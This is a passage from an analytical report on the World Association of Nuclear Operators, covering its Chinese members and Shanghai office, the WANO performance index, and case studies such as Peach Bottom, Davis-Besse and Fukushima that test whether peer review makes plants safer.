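In May 2026 two of WANO's governors were Chinese executives. Zhang Yi, chairman of Jiangsu Nuclear Power Corporation, represented the Moscow centre. Zou Zhengyu, general manager of China National Nuclear Power (CNNP), the CNNC subsidiary that runs the group's plants, represented the Tokyo centre. Zhang probably holds the nominated seat, because an Armenian operator's executive chairs the Moscow board and Russia's Rosenergoatom is presumably the largest member. If so, the Moscow members chose a Chinese governor.

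CGN had no governor that year, although it had often been prominent in WANO before. He Yu of CGN was WANO's president until October 2011, when members met in Shenzhen, CGN's home city. WANO (2015) records that they voted unanimously there for post-Fukushima reforms, including more frequent reviews. He Yu was still a governor in 2015, along with Chen Hua, then president of CNNP.

Chinese plants have also tried out new WANO methods. In 2021 two reactors at Qinshan, along with plants in the Netherlands, Armenia and South Korea, joined a pilot of Action for Excellence, WANO's plan for improving members' performance.

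Some Chinese practitioners now help foreign plants. 闫 describes a support mission to Vogtle in which Han Jie, a chief technician at Sanmen, helped fix longstanding equipment problems on the American AP1000s. Hungarian teams have visited Tianwan several times to learn how it commissions and runs Russian reactors. These visits are good evidence of contact between practitioners, though 闫 does not credit WANO with arranging them. The article celebrates Chinese expertise and includes no American account of the repair at Vogtle.

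### The Shanghai office

CNNC dates the idea of a Shanghai centre to 2013, when it and WANO discussed how the association should adapt to China's rapid reactor construction. WANO's board unanimously backed the proposal in Paris in June 2017. CNNC announced that the centre would become WANO's fifth regional centre once members approved it that October. It also expected Shanghai to host a general meeting in 2021.

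Progress was slower than that. The members voted on 21 February 2019, at a meeting in South Africa, and they approved something smaller than a regional centre. The plan has three stages:

1. A branch office with about 40 staff, under the control of WANO's London office.
2. A support centre, still under London, with enough skilled people to help the other regional centres.
3. A full regional centre, if the members approve it in a further vote.

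*WANO's members vote to establish a new Branch Office and Support Centre*, published on CNNC's website, gives WANO's explanation of the third stage. The plan therefore let foreign members see how the office worked before they decided on its final status.

WANO completed the office's registration in April 2020. Its first director was Joel Bohlmann, formerly WANO's company secretary, and its three deputies came from SPIC, CGN and CNNP (Dalton, 2020, *WANO / Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office*). The pandemic delayed the hiring of staff and their training at the other centres. The office officially opened in November 2021, with Chinese industry leaders and city officials attending. That year WANO also prepared the first 11 lead reviewers for qualification, and several regional centres helped assess them. Involving outside examiners was a sensible precaution, since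 a new office could otherwise have set its own standard for reviewers' competence.

By May 2026 the office had reached the second stage and had 68 staff, who spoke 11 languages, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. Tokyo had 130 staff at the time, about twice as many, and Paris had 157 at the end of 2025. Atlanta lists only 11 staff, but it has INPO beside it. WANO does not publish the nationalities of the Shanghai staff, and the number of languages is a poor guide because one person may speak several.

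Chen Hua now directs the office and sits on WANO's executive team with the heads of the four regional centres. This appears to be the same Chen Hua who ran CNNP in 2015. If so, a former head of the company that runs CNNC's plants has replaced a WANO official. Such appointments are not unusual at WANO. The Tokyo centre's director came from the South Korean operator, the Paris centre's came from a Finnish one, and the Atlanta centre's still works for INPO.

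WANO's chief executive, Chigusa, said in February 2026 that the plan for a fifth regional centre was on track (Dalton, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*, 2026). The next general meeting took place in Tokyo from 28 to 30 September, and World Nuclear News' report on it, *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026), mentions no vote on Shanghai. The office therefore still seems to be at the second stage, more than seven years after the members first approved it.

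### Independent office or national influence

When the members approved the office in 2019, Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, promised that it would be "international, independent, technology agnostic and capable of carrying out all WANO functions". He called the first two qualities vital because WANO relies on a diversity of views. In a joint statement, the Chinese members promised to support the office and spoke of safety in Asia and the wider world.

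Chinese official accounts also describe a national purpose for the centre. CNNC wrote in 2017 that the centre would carry out President Xi Jinping's call for "an active involvement in global governance", and that central ministries and the Shanghai government had supported it. The company's account of the 2019 vote, in World-Energy's *CNNC* (2020), links the office to the Communist Party's 19th congress and to the contribution of "Chinese wisdom". The Pudong government's *World Association of Nuclear Operators opens office in Pudong* says the office would help the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

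The two sides even described the vote differently. WANO's chairman said the proposal had the "overwhelming support" of the membership. CNNC called the vote unanimous and announced that the "WANO Shanghai Center" had officially landed, although the members had approved only a branch office and a support centre. Companies often exaggerate in news releases, but a reader of CNNC's account would think the question of regional status had been settled, when WANO had deliberately left it open.

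If Beijing treats good standing in WANO as a national achievement, Chinese companies have a reason to take its reviews seriously and to release good staff for them. Other members have national interests too. But prestige can also make faults harder to admit. 闫 presents China's high scores on WANO's performance indicators as a foundation for exporting its reactors, and a company that sells reactors on its safety record has more to lose from a frank report, though confidentiality reduces that pressure.

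The office's independence will depend on who controls it and who works there. London manages it for now. A full regional centre would have its own governing board and, under the present rules, would send three governors to the main board. If all the Chinese plants switched their affiliation to Shanghai, the Chinese groups would probably dominate the regional board, whereas CGN is one of 21 voting members in Paris. The Chinese groups might gain little on the main board, because they would give up the seats they now hold through Moscow and Tokyo. Their larger loss could be everyday contact with foreign operators, since CGN would deal less with EDF, and SPIC less with the American operators. A centre that also served other Asian countries would come closer to what Prozesky promised.

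The mix of reviewers will also affect how independent the reviews are. During the pandemic, WANO staffed some pre-startup reviews with qualified people already in the host country. In some cases, the plant's own simulator trainers watched its control-room crews and shared the results with the WANO team. WANO used these emergency measures in more than one country. A large permanent office in Shanghai would make local staffing easier and cheaper in normal times too. To keep reviews independent, WANO would have to continue paying to bring foreign reviewers to Chinese plants. Its practice of seeking at least one reviewer from each regional centre would help.

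CNNC will host the next general meeting in Shanghai in 2028. That would be a natural time to vote on regional status, although WANO has not announced a vote. CNNC may also supply WANO's next president, since at least three past presidents came from the country hosting the next meeting: He Yu before Shenzhen, a Russian executive before Moscow in 2013, and the head of Tokyo Electric Power Company before Tokyo.

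## What the public record shows about reviews of Chinese plants

WANO publishes no results for individual plants, so most of what outsiders know about its reviews in China comes from the Chinese government. China belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties meet about every three years to examine each other's national reports. China's reports give the number of review teams that visited its plants and mention a few of their findings. Chinese operators and ministries also publicise their reactors' scores on the WANO index, which combines several performance measures into a mark out of 100.

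The national reports are better evidence that reviewers came than of what they found, because the government chose which findings to include. Other governments can question the reports. For the April 2026 meeting, parties had to submit reports by 1 September 2025, send written questions by mid-December and answer them by mid-March, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). China's turn came on 17 April, according to GMT8 Press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026). Other WANO members could easily have spotted an invented WANO visit, but they would find it much harder to challenge a flattering selection of findings, because they have promised to keep the rest confidential.

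### The first report

In its first *National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), the Chinese government wrote that all its operating plants had joined WANO. China then had three working reactors, one at Qinshan and two at Daya Bay. The plants were therefore members more than seven years before the 2006 map that shows their membership.

The government presented WANO mainly as a way for Chinese engineers to learn from faults reported by plants abroad and reduce human error at home. The outside safety reviews it described came from the IAEA, whose OSART teams examined Qinshan and Daya Bay before and after they began operating. Both plants' first crews also trained abroad, Qinshan's in Japan, Yugoslavia, Germany and Spain, and Daya Bay's in France.

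The report also gives performance figures for each reactor, including poor ones. In 1995 Daya Bay's first unit was able to produce only 49 percent of its maximum possible output, mostly because of unplanned losses. The three reactors averaged 5.9 automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running, which is roughly a year's operation. By 1997 the average had fallen to 2.3. New plants often improve like this as their staff correct early faults, so these figures do not show that WANO caused the improvement.

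China published the same kind of figures for its reactors again in 2016, in an appendix on WANO's performance indicators. A member's government has therefore released data on individual reactors even though WANO's review reports are confidential.

### How many reviews took place

By the end of 2015, Chinese plants had hosted 32 WANO peer reviews and 11 OSART missions, according to China's *Seventh National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016). WANO conducted most of its reviews from 2013 to 2015, when its stricter post-Fukushima timetable applied and China was starting several reactors a year.

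| Period | WANO reviews | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2012 | 10 | The total of 32, less the 22 reviews in the next row |
| 2013 to 2015 | 22, plus 4 follow-ups | 16 pre-startup reviews, 2 corporate reviews and 4 others |
| 2016 to January 2019 (planned) | 14 | 7 pre-startup reviews, 5 reviews of operating plants, 1 follow-up and 1 narrower visit |

The figure of ten assumes that the government's total of 32 excluded the four follow-ups. If the total included them, only six reviews took place before 2013. Ten is more plausible, because WANO had reviewed every commercial plant in the world by the end of 2009, when China had six. WANO then made follow-up visits to three of those six in 2013 and 2014, which implies that it had reviewed the three again in about 2011 or 2012, bringing the count to at least nine.

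The seventh report also has an appendix that lists each review, and its entries do not match the totals in the text.

| WANO visits, 2013 to 2015 | Total in the text | Entries in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-startup reviews | 16 | 13 |
| Corporate reviews | 2 | 2 |
| Other reviews and visits | 4 | 6 |
| Follow-ups | 4 | 4 |
| All visits | 26 | 25 |

One missing entry would explain the difference of one in the overall total. The appendix lists no pre-startup review for the first reactor at Changjiang, in Hainan, although the same report lists Changjiang as in commercial operation by the end of 2015. Either the plant started without the review that WANO requires, or someone left the review off the list. An omission is more likely, because the lists contain other clerical errors. For example, Fangchenggang 1 is listed with a completed pre-startup review in March 2015 and a planned one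 in March 2016, and the second entry was probably meant for Fangchenggang 2.

The rest of the gap may come from how officials classified the visits. In June 2013 a WANO team went to Hongyanhe 2, which had not yet started up, to watch the control-room crews and check whether the plant had applied the lessons in WANO's Significant Operating Experience Reports. The government may have counted this as a pre-startup review. Including it and Changjiang 1 would bring the number to 15, one short of 16. The mismatch is small and doesn't suggest that China invented reviews, but it does make "16 pre-startup reviews" an approximate figure.

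The list also allows a rough check on WANO's four-year timetable. Three operating plants had a full review between 2013 and 2015: Tianwan, Third Qinshan and Qinshan Phase II. Qinshan Phase II had received a follow-up visit in October 2013, so its next full review, in July 2015, came roughly on schedule. Hongyanhe was already operating in 2013, but its first full WANO review in either list was due in 2018, about five years later. WANO teams did visit the site in 2013, 2014 and 2015 to look at its new reactors, but a pre-startup team concentrates on the reactor that is about to start.

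China expected four IAEA missions to its plants from 2016 to 2018. It had reported 11 missions by the end of 2015, and the IAEA counted 13 by 2019. If both used the same definition, at least two of the four planned missions did not happen on time. The 14 WANO reviews planned for the same period may also have been delayed.

More recent totals must be much higher. China had 47 operating reactors in June 2019 and 64 at the start of November 2026. If WANO kept to its rule, it carried out at least 17 more pre-startup reviews in those seven years, along with regular reviews of a larger fleet. An IAEA country profile cites an eighth national report, and China has since filed another, which other governments discussed in 2026.

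### Chinese teams did most of the reviewing

The appendix lists 59 reviews of all kinds, of which 25 are WANO's and one is the IAEA's, a follow-up at Hongyanhe. Chinese organisations carried out the other 33 by themselves. CNNC's companies did 17, the China Nuclear Energy Association nine and CGN seven.

Some of these domestic reviews were substantial. CGN sent teams to Ningde, Hongyanhe and Ling Ao to examine eight areas, including operations and maintenance. Each review took about three weeks, as long as many WANO reviews. Other domestic reviews were narrow, and a few had little to do with safety, such as CNNC's reviews of how its Fuqing plant handled foreign affairs and managed its investments.

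Domestic reviewers need no interpreters, know the Chinese rules, and can come back more often. But a CGN reviewer at a CGN plant works for the same group as the managers under review, and may one day want a job from them. The China Nuclear Energy Association is more independent because it can bring in reviewers from competing groups. None of these teams brings experience of how plants in other countries solve the same problems, and gaining that experience was the original reason for joining WANO.

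China also sends specialists on WANO and IAEA reviews abroad. A Chinese engineer who has spent two weeks looking for weaknesses at a foreign plant should be better at finding them at home, so this work may have improved the domestic reviews. The government does not say how many specialists it has sent.

### The few published findings

The 22 reviews from 2013 to 2015 must each have produced a list of areas for improvement. The Chinese government published four examples of good practice but only two of areas for improvement: plants did too little to analyse recurring events, and managers were not strict enough when they observed work. It did not name the plants or say how many findings there were.

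Weak analysis of recurring events means that a plant repairs each fault but does not find out why similar ones keep happening. In management observations, managers watch people work and correct bad habits. If they do this carelessly, bad habits last until they cause an incident. Both weaknesses make a plant worse at finding its own faults, and a WANO team that visits for two weeks every few years cannot make up for that.

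Elsewhere in the same report, China described two incidents that show the kind of pattern a plant ought to study. In July 2014 a swarm of jellyfish clogged the seawater intake screens that protect the cooling pumps at Hongyanhe. A pump stopped, and Unit 2 shut down automatically. Unit 1 shut down for much the same reason. Thirteen months later sea cucumbers clogged the screens at Ningde 3, shutting down that reactor too. The government did not connect these incidents with WANO's finding, and marine life has shut down reactors in many countries, so a repeat does not prove carelessness. But Hongyanhe and Ningde both belong to CGN and to WANO's Paris centre, and both organisations are meant to pass on warnings of this sort.

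The good practices were planning maintenance shutdowns, communicating with the public, adding backup cooling to reduce the risk of core damage, and fixing a corrosion problem. The corrosion fix is the most useful to an outsider because an engineer elsewhere could copy it from a one-sentence description. A plant had stopped its copper tubes from corroding by making the generator's cooling water more alkaline.

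Four strengths and two weaknesses are too few to judge a fleet by, and the government had an interest in choosing mild weaknesses. The IAEA publishes much more than WANO does, so its reviews can be compared with the government's summaries of them. In July 2010 an IAEA team reviewed China's nuclear regulator and made 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions, all of which China acknowledged in its seventh report. A 2019 government white paper, reproduced by China Daily, described that review and three others as giving "full recognition" to China's good practices. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the white paper would not guess that the 2010 team had proposed 79 improvements. The government's summary of WANO's findings may well have left out the most serious criticisms in the same way.

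The IAEA's own public statements are courteous too. In June 2025 it finished a 17-day mission to San'ao, a new CGN plant, and announced that the operator had shown a commitment to safety (IAEA, 2025). When another of its teams reviewed the Chinese regulator the following month, the IAEA praised the government's "unequivocal support" for a strong regulator and said the team had proposed specific improvements. This fits Prozesky's argument that reviewers speak more gently when the public is listening. But people living near San'ao can still find out who examined the plant, when, and against which standards, while WANO tells them none of this about its own reviews.

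### Reviewing Tianwan 6 from a distance

In January 2021 WANO carried out the pre-startup review of Tianwan 6 remotely, because the pandemic made it very hard to bring foreign reviewers into China. The reactor, a Chinese design, started up in May 2021. If WANO had waited for the borders to reopen, the plant might have started without any international review.

Much of a review can be done remotely. The advance package and first calls to counterparts come before any visit, and reviewers can interview a shift manager by video through an interpreter. They can also watch a control-room crew in the simulator by camera, or rely on the plant's own trainers to observe, as some WANO teams did during the pandemic.

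The biggest loss in a video review is the reviewer's freedom to look around. On site, a reviewer can turn down a corridor that is not on the route, open a cupboard, or notice that two workers have stopped talking. On a video call, someone from the plant decides where to point the camera. Even an honest guide walks past things that have become familiar, and plants invite outsiders mainly to notice those things.

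How much a remote review misses therefore depends on the subject. Missing procedures and gaps in training show up in documents, so a remote team has a fair chance of finding them. Poor housekeeping, careless fire precautions and loose objects near open machinery are harder to see on a screen, yet fire protection and stray objects are among the usual subjects of safety-significant findings. Using the plant's trainers as observers also weakens the simulator exercise. They know the crews' jobs thoroughly, but they trained those crews, so a bad performance reflects on them.

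A remote review also gives the team less chance to combine its evidence, because it has to work across several time zones with interpreters and scheduled calls. If reviewers on site suspect a problem one evening, they can look into it the next morning. They also talk to staff over lunch, when people sometimes mention things they would leave out of a formal interview.

A new reactor is perhaps the best kind of plant to review remotely, since much of what reviewers judge there is still only planned. A remote review would miss more at a plant that had run for twenty years, where worn equipment and established habits matter more than documents. WANO has not published the findings from Tianwan 6, so outsiders cannot compare them with those from an ordinary visit. WANO could test the remote method by checking the first full on-site review afterwards and counting the problems that must already have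 existed in January 2021. It has the information to do this for every plant it reviewed remotely.

### How the WANO index works

Because the reviews are secret, people who want to judge Chinese plants often turn to the WANO index. It starts from figures that each plant reports about itself. The ten indicators in China's 1998 report give a good idea of them:

- how much of its possible output the reactor was available to produce, and how much it lost unexpectedly
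- how often it shut down automatically
- how ready its emergency cooling and emergency power systems were
- the total radiation dose to its workers
- leaks from its fuel, the purity of its water, its thermal efficiency, its solid radioactive waste and its rate of industrial accidents.

The index gives points for several such indicators, up to a total of 100. No reactor can have perfect figures, because it has to stop for refuelling and its workers always receive some radiation. Many reactors still score exactly 100, so the index must give full points for reaching a set level on each indicator and nothing extra for doing better than that.

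WANO has changed its calculation rules. This example uses invented weights and limits to show only the method. A plant gets all the points for an indicator if it reaches the "full marks" level, none at the "no marks" level, and a proportional share in between.

| Indicator | Points available | Full marks | No marks | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 40 | 90% or more | 70% | 91%: 40 points | 84%: 28 points |
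| Automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours | 30 | 0.5 or fewer | 2.5 | 0: 30 points | 1.5: 15 points |
| Total dose to workers, in man-sieverts | 30 | 0.6 or less | 1.6 | 0.5: 30 points | 0.8: 24 points |
| Score | 100 | | | 100 | 67 |

Plant B's availability, for example, is 14 points above the bottom of a 20-point range, so it scores 14/20 of 40, or 28. The score distinguishes a good plant from a mediocre one quite well, but it can't distinguish Plant A from a still better plant with 97 percent availability and half the dose, because both would score 100.

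The result also mixes safety with production. Availability matters to safety, since a plant that keeps breaking down is probably badly maintained. But it also measures how much electricity the owner can sell, and safety and production can conflict. A manager can protect the score in the short run by delaying a shutdown needed to repair a small leak.

### Chinese scores

Chinese reactors do very well on the index.

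| Year | Reactors covered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Reactors in China | 12 scored 100 | Government white paper |
| 2021 | 22 CNNC reactors | 19 expected to score 100, average 99.51 | China Daily |
| 2023 | 54 reactors in China | 33 scored 100 | WNTI |

China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks on WANO* (2022) gives an average score of 99.51 for CNNC's 22 reactors in 2021. If 19 of them scored 100, the other three averaged about 96.4, so even CNNC's weakest reactors were close to the maximum.

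The 2023 figures come from *China Country Review* (2025), a set of slides from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), a body for companies that ship nuclear materials. By these figures, 61 percent of the 54 reactors scored 100, and WNTI says China's average was among the best of any country. The number of perfect scores almost tripled in five years, partly because the fleet grew. The 61 percent and CNNC's 86 percent in 2021 are not comparable, because they cover different reactors in different years.

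The white paper compared Chinese reactors with others, which is more informative when every plant scores close to 100. It reported that in WANO's recent rankings of similar reactors, Chinese ones did better than the world median on more than 80 percent of indicators and reached what it called the world's advanced level on more than 70 percent. It did not name the indicators, up to a fifth of the total, on which Chinese reactors were at or below the median.

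The Chinese fleet's scores look better than they otherwise would because new reactors do not count towards the average at first. China Daily reported that the 22 CNNC reactors in the average were those that "met the calculation conditions". The reactors left out were probably the newest, which had not yet produced enough data. Tianwan 6, which had started up that year, does not appear among the 19 reactors expected to get full marks. One would most expect mistakes from new crews on new equipment, which is why WANO reviews plants before startup.

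Young reactors that do count also have some advantages. Workers receive most of their radiation when a reactor is open for refuelling and maintenance, and a new one has not yet been through many such shutdowns. China reported that Ningde's workers received a total of 0.026 man-sieverts in 2013, 0.786 in 2014 and 1.841 in 2015. This seventyfold rise came partly from the reactors the plant was adding, but mostly from the start of refuelling. A fleet with many new reactors will therefore have low doses for a while, however well it is managed.

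High scores are still decent evidence that Chinese operators keep their reactors running steadily, with few sudden shutdowns and modest doses to workers. In 1995, China's three reactors shut down automatically nearly six times per year of operation. Most Chinese reactors now score 100, which would not be possible if they still shut down that often.

### Why a perfect score says little about rare accidents

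The public worries about accidents that melt fuel and release radioactive material, but the index counts small, frequent events because a plant can measure those every quarter. Severe accidents are so rare that even a long clean record is weak evidence of how likely they are.

According to the white paper, by June 2019 Chinese reactors had run for more than 300 reactor-years without an event at level 2 or above on the international scale, which runs from 0 for a minor deviation to 7 for Chernobyl and Fukushima. A safe fleet that averages one core melt every 10,000 reactor-years would have about a 97 percent chance of getting through 300 reactor-years without one. A dangerous fleet with ten times that rate would still have a 74 percent chance, so the record barely helps to tell the two apart. In a country with 64 reactors, however, the dangerous fleet would have a core melt about every 16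 years on average, compared with about every 156 years for the safe one.

The indicators most relevant to severe accidents are those for emergency systems. In 1997 Daya Bay reported a figure of 0.014 for its emergency power supply, which means roughly that a backup line was out of action 1.4 percent of the time. If two such lines failed independently, both would be out for less than two hours a year. That is reassuring as long as no single event disables both, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Records of routine tests could not have predicted that failure.

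China found a weakness of this kind at Qinshan, where the first reactor had been running since 1991. After Fukushima, the Chinese regulator inspected the country's plants and concluded that Qinshan's flood defences would be insufficient if the highest storm surge coincided with the highest tide. Builders started improvements in December 2012 and finished a year later. Every operating plant except Tianwan also had to add or rebuild equipment that removes hydrogen, the gas that exploded at Fukushima. A low sea wall does not affect availability, automatic shutdowns or radiation doses until water comes over it. A WANO review might have missed the problem as well, since its teams do not evaluate a plant's design.

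Plants report their own figures to WANO, and in China companies publicize perfect scores in news releases and the government cites them in a white paper. This gives managers a reason to protect their scores as well as the plant, which they could do without lying. For example, the indicator in China's 1998 report counted only automatic shutdowns, so an operator could have kept the figure down by stopping the reactor by hand just before the safety system did. WANO's visiting teams can compare a plant's figures with its logbooks, which makes crude falsification risky, but they visit only every few years and do not publish their findings.

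The index is most useful when it falls. A reactor that drops from 100 to 85 has a problem to investigate, and WANO now uses its quarterly indicators this way. For a reactor that stays at 100, the reviewers' confidential list of weaknesses is likely to be far more informative than the score.

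## Do peer reviews make plants safer?

A peer review makes a plant safer only if the plant corrects the weaknesses that reviewers find. Nobody can count the accidents that these corrections prevent, so the evidence comes from case histories, trends in plant performance, and investigations of serious failures at plants that had hosted reviews. Most of the favourable evidence concerns INPO, which has more power over its members than WANO does, so this evidence does not show that WANO works equally well.

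### Rees's study and the American trend

*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) was the first in-depth account of how American nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island. Rees judged the industry's self-regulation through INPO a surprising success. He called it "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to shared standards because each depends on the conduct of the rest.

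According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* (2012), Rees sorted the lessons of the Three Mile Island accident into four themes: management involvement, standards, learning from experience, and professionalism. Learning from experience mattered because the type of relief valve that stuck open in the accident had failed eleven other times, but the industry had not shared that knowledge. INPO gave the industry a routine way to share what it learned.

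A case study like Rees's can show how pressure from other companies reaches a badly run plant, but it is less able to show how much safer INPO made the plants, because every American nuclear utility had joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with.

American plants did improve a great deal. The average reactor produced about 60 percent of its maximum possible output in the early 1980s and about 90 percent by 2003, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough*. Steadier running is some evidence of better safety, but INPO was only one of several possible causes:

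- After Three Mile Island, the NRC set new requirements for crucial equipment and began to treat human performance as part of plant safety.
- Operators gained experience, which also helped China's first reactors to run more steadily.
- Utilities earn more when their reactors run more, so they had a commercial reason to fix unreliable equipment.
- The average rises whenever an owner permanently closes a poor plant, even if the others stay the same.

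All of this happened over the same two decades, so the national trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO.

### How the pressure worked at Peach Bottom

Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote a confidential history of the Peach Bottom case for the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. The company's president sent that history to the regulator (Austin, 1988). Pate had INPO's reputation to defend, but he attached its reports from the time, and the company accepted full responsibility without disputing his chronology.

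INPO noticed the decline early. After its evaluation in December 1984, it told the company's top executives that managers and supervisors showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work. A year later it gave Peach Bottom a 5, its lowest grade. The Oil Spill Commission later reported that this grade triggers a shutdown, but the plant kept operating until the regulator closed it in March 1987.

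During those months Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. He complained, among other things, that operators had mishandled control rods in March 1986 and had not been trained on similar mistakes at other plants. INPO raised the grade slightly, to 4, after an evaluation that October. The NRC was making much the same criticisms, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November.

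The evidence that closed the plant came from people working there. In late 1986 the company assigned six General Electric engineers to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to management without result, then told the NRC about the operators' behavior, including sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told company investigators that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at once, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

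Four INPO teams had visited the plant between December 1984 and October 1986. They recognised that supervision was lax, but Pate's chronology mentions no report of sleeping before the shutdown. Operators can stay awake while visitors are watching, but they would find it much harder to hide sleeping from someone who works the same shift for months.

After the shutdown, INPO set up a panel of five industry members at the company's request. The panel and Pate both told the company that head office was at fault as well as the operators. Senior managers resisted this. In September 1987 an INPO team found many of the problems INPO had listed in 1984 and gave the plant another rating of 5. The company let INPO see its interviews about the sleeping only after Pate insisted.

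In January 1988 Pate asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. These organisations had financial or legal power over the company that INPO lacked. By the end of the month the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business, and its top executives were later dismissed.

INPO diagnosed the problem correctly, and its pressure probably made the eventual changes at head office more thorough. But its private criticism had achieved little before the regulator acted, which is a discouraging precedent for WANO, since WANO has less power over its members.

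### What the reviewers missed at Davis-Besse

The reviewers knew Peach Bottom was a bad plant, but Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had an excellent reputation. In March 2002 its staff found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through almost 17 centimetres of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, was holding back the water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant.

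INPO had warned the industry about this hazard. It issued 18 documents from 1981 to 2002, most of them on boric acid corrosion, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. In 1993 American operators received a detailed account of a nozzle crack at the French plant Bugey and were asked to examine their own inspection programmes.

Davis-Besse did not act on these warnings, although it had direct experience of the problem. In 1998 boric acid dissolved one nut on a valve there and almost dissolved another. In May 2001 one of the plant's engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop, including that red or brown deposits mean serious corrosion. A year earlier, workers at Davis-Besse had filmed large red-brown deposits on top of the reactor.

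The task force found several reasons for the neglect. Managers put production first and assumed that dry boric acid on a hot surface would do little harm. The plant's spending on engineering fell by almost 60 percent in real terms between 1991 and 2001. The plant also had a plan to cut larger openings that would have made the top of the reactor easier to inspect and clean, but deferred it at least 11 times.

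INPO's reviewers do not seem to have recognised this decline. NRC (1994) compared INPO's evaluation of Davis-Besse with its own and concluded that the two had reached essentially the same overall view. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state that INPO gave the plant a 1, its top grade, and conclude that INPO had no effective evaluation programme. INPO keeps its grades private, so the grade is hard to check, but it fits the plant's reputation. Davis-Besse regularly ranked among the top 15 American plants for output. In 2001, while acid was eating through the reactor's lid, it produced 99.7 percent of its possible output.

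The course notes go too far in dismissing the whole programme because of one failure. The regulator, the NRC, had its own inspectors stationed at the plant and still missed the corrosion. The audit agency of the US Congress found that the NRC had regarded the owner as a good performer (GAO, 2004). An early top grade may also have been deserved. Lew Myers of the operating company said at a 2002 meeting that the plant had once been well managed and that the company could document where standards began to decline (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting*, 2002).

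But later review teams had opportunities to notice the decline. Boric acid clogged the air coolers inside the reactor building so often that workers cleaned them dozens of times between late 1998 and May 2001. A team that could not see the top of the reactor could still have asked why. Plants with good reputations may need sceptical reviewers more than you would think from their grades, because both staff and reviewers expect to find nothing wrong.

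Duke Power paid attention to the same kind of warning and found it useful. Its representative Mike Tuckman told WANO's members in 2003 that the company had learned from the French operator EDF's experience of cracks in reactor heads. In 2001, inspections at Duke's Oconee plant found extensive cracking of a more dangerous kind, and the NRC then asked operators of similar reactors to look for it. The inspection that followed at Davis-Besse revealed the cavity. Sharing experience between companies therefore helped to expose the damage, although too late to prevent it.

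### WANO's own doubts

WANO's members were unusually frank about their failures at their 2003 general meeting in Berlin. Rolf Gullberg, who chaired the Paris centre, listed severe incidents at members' sites in Britain, Germany, France, Hungary, Japan and the United States. Sig Berg, WANO's managing director, said the association should ask itself, "Have we prevented events?"

The Paks plant in Hungary hosted WANO's first peer review in 1992 and appeared to be a conscientious member. But in April 2003, a badly designed and badly operated cleaning system damaged the nuclear fuel inside it. The chairman of WANO's Moscow centre told the meeting that the plant's layers of protection had completely broken down.

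WANO had looked for common causes of such events and found that staff at the plants had come to accept faulty equipment and felt pressure to keep producing. Berg thought the most dangerous cause was a belief that performance was still good when it no longer was. A visiting team can challenge that belief, but the plant's managers have to be willing to listen.

In July 2001 British Energy, which generated a fifth of Britain's electricity, became the first company to host a WANO corporate peer review. By its own account, the areas needing improvement were "just about everything". Reviewers found that the company had not made clear to its staff that nuclear safety came first. Its plants were in poor condition, and it made little use of lessons from events elsewhere. At the follow-up in June 2003, the company had better procedures, but overall progress was "unacceptably slow".

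British Energy was also close to insolvency, which reviewers could not fix. Its reactors' performance had declined since the late 1990s, while American reactors were improving. WANO membership therefore did not guarantee improvement, but it gave British Energy an honest diagnosis that its own managers might not have provided.

Gullberg's list also included data falsification at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), one of the largest companies in WANO and the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. WANO's members knew about the falsification eight years before the Fukushima accident.

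### What membership did not prevent at Fukushima

Like every other commercial plant, Fukushima Daiichi had hosted at least one WANO team by the end of 2009. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut off its power and flooded its emergency generators.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes the Fukushima disaster to poor assessment of natural hazards at the site, TEPCO's approach to risk, and the design of the reactors. Only TEPCO's approach to risk was clearly a subject for WANO, whose teams did not judge whether a sea wall was high enough or whether generators were in a safe place. Peer reviews at the time focused on daily operation and did not cover emergency preparedness or the handling of severe accidents. This was another serious gap, because the Japanese government later found that TEPCO's staff had not been trained effectively for such an emergency.

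Even an excellent review of Fukushima Daiichi might therefore have missed what mattered most, as it might have at Qinshan.

The limited scope of the reviews explains only part of the failure. WANO's original purpose was to pass warnings from one plant to another, and the industry had received a warning about flooding in December 1999, when a storm flooded part of the French plant at Le Blayais. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses Le Blayais and Fukushima to argue that the industry still overlooks incidents that could warn of worse ones. It adds that WANO lacks real authority and offers its members no effective incentive, so it mainly shares information, which is necessary but not enough.

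### The post-Fukushima commission

WANO set up a commission in April 2011 to decide what it should change. Its 14 members were senior industry figures from 12 countries, and no regulators or outside critics took part. Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation chaired it. The members included Gao Ligang of CGN and executives from Russian, American and Japanese companies, according to a slide presentation by WANO's George Felgate.

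The commission still found much to correct. Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* lists five recommendations: widen WANO's activities, plan a worldwide response to emergencies, improve WANO's credibility, make it more visible and transparent, and make it more consistent internally. The proposals on credibility and consistency suggest that the commission doubted whether WANO's reviews were rigorous enough and whether its regional centres were all working to the same standard.

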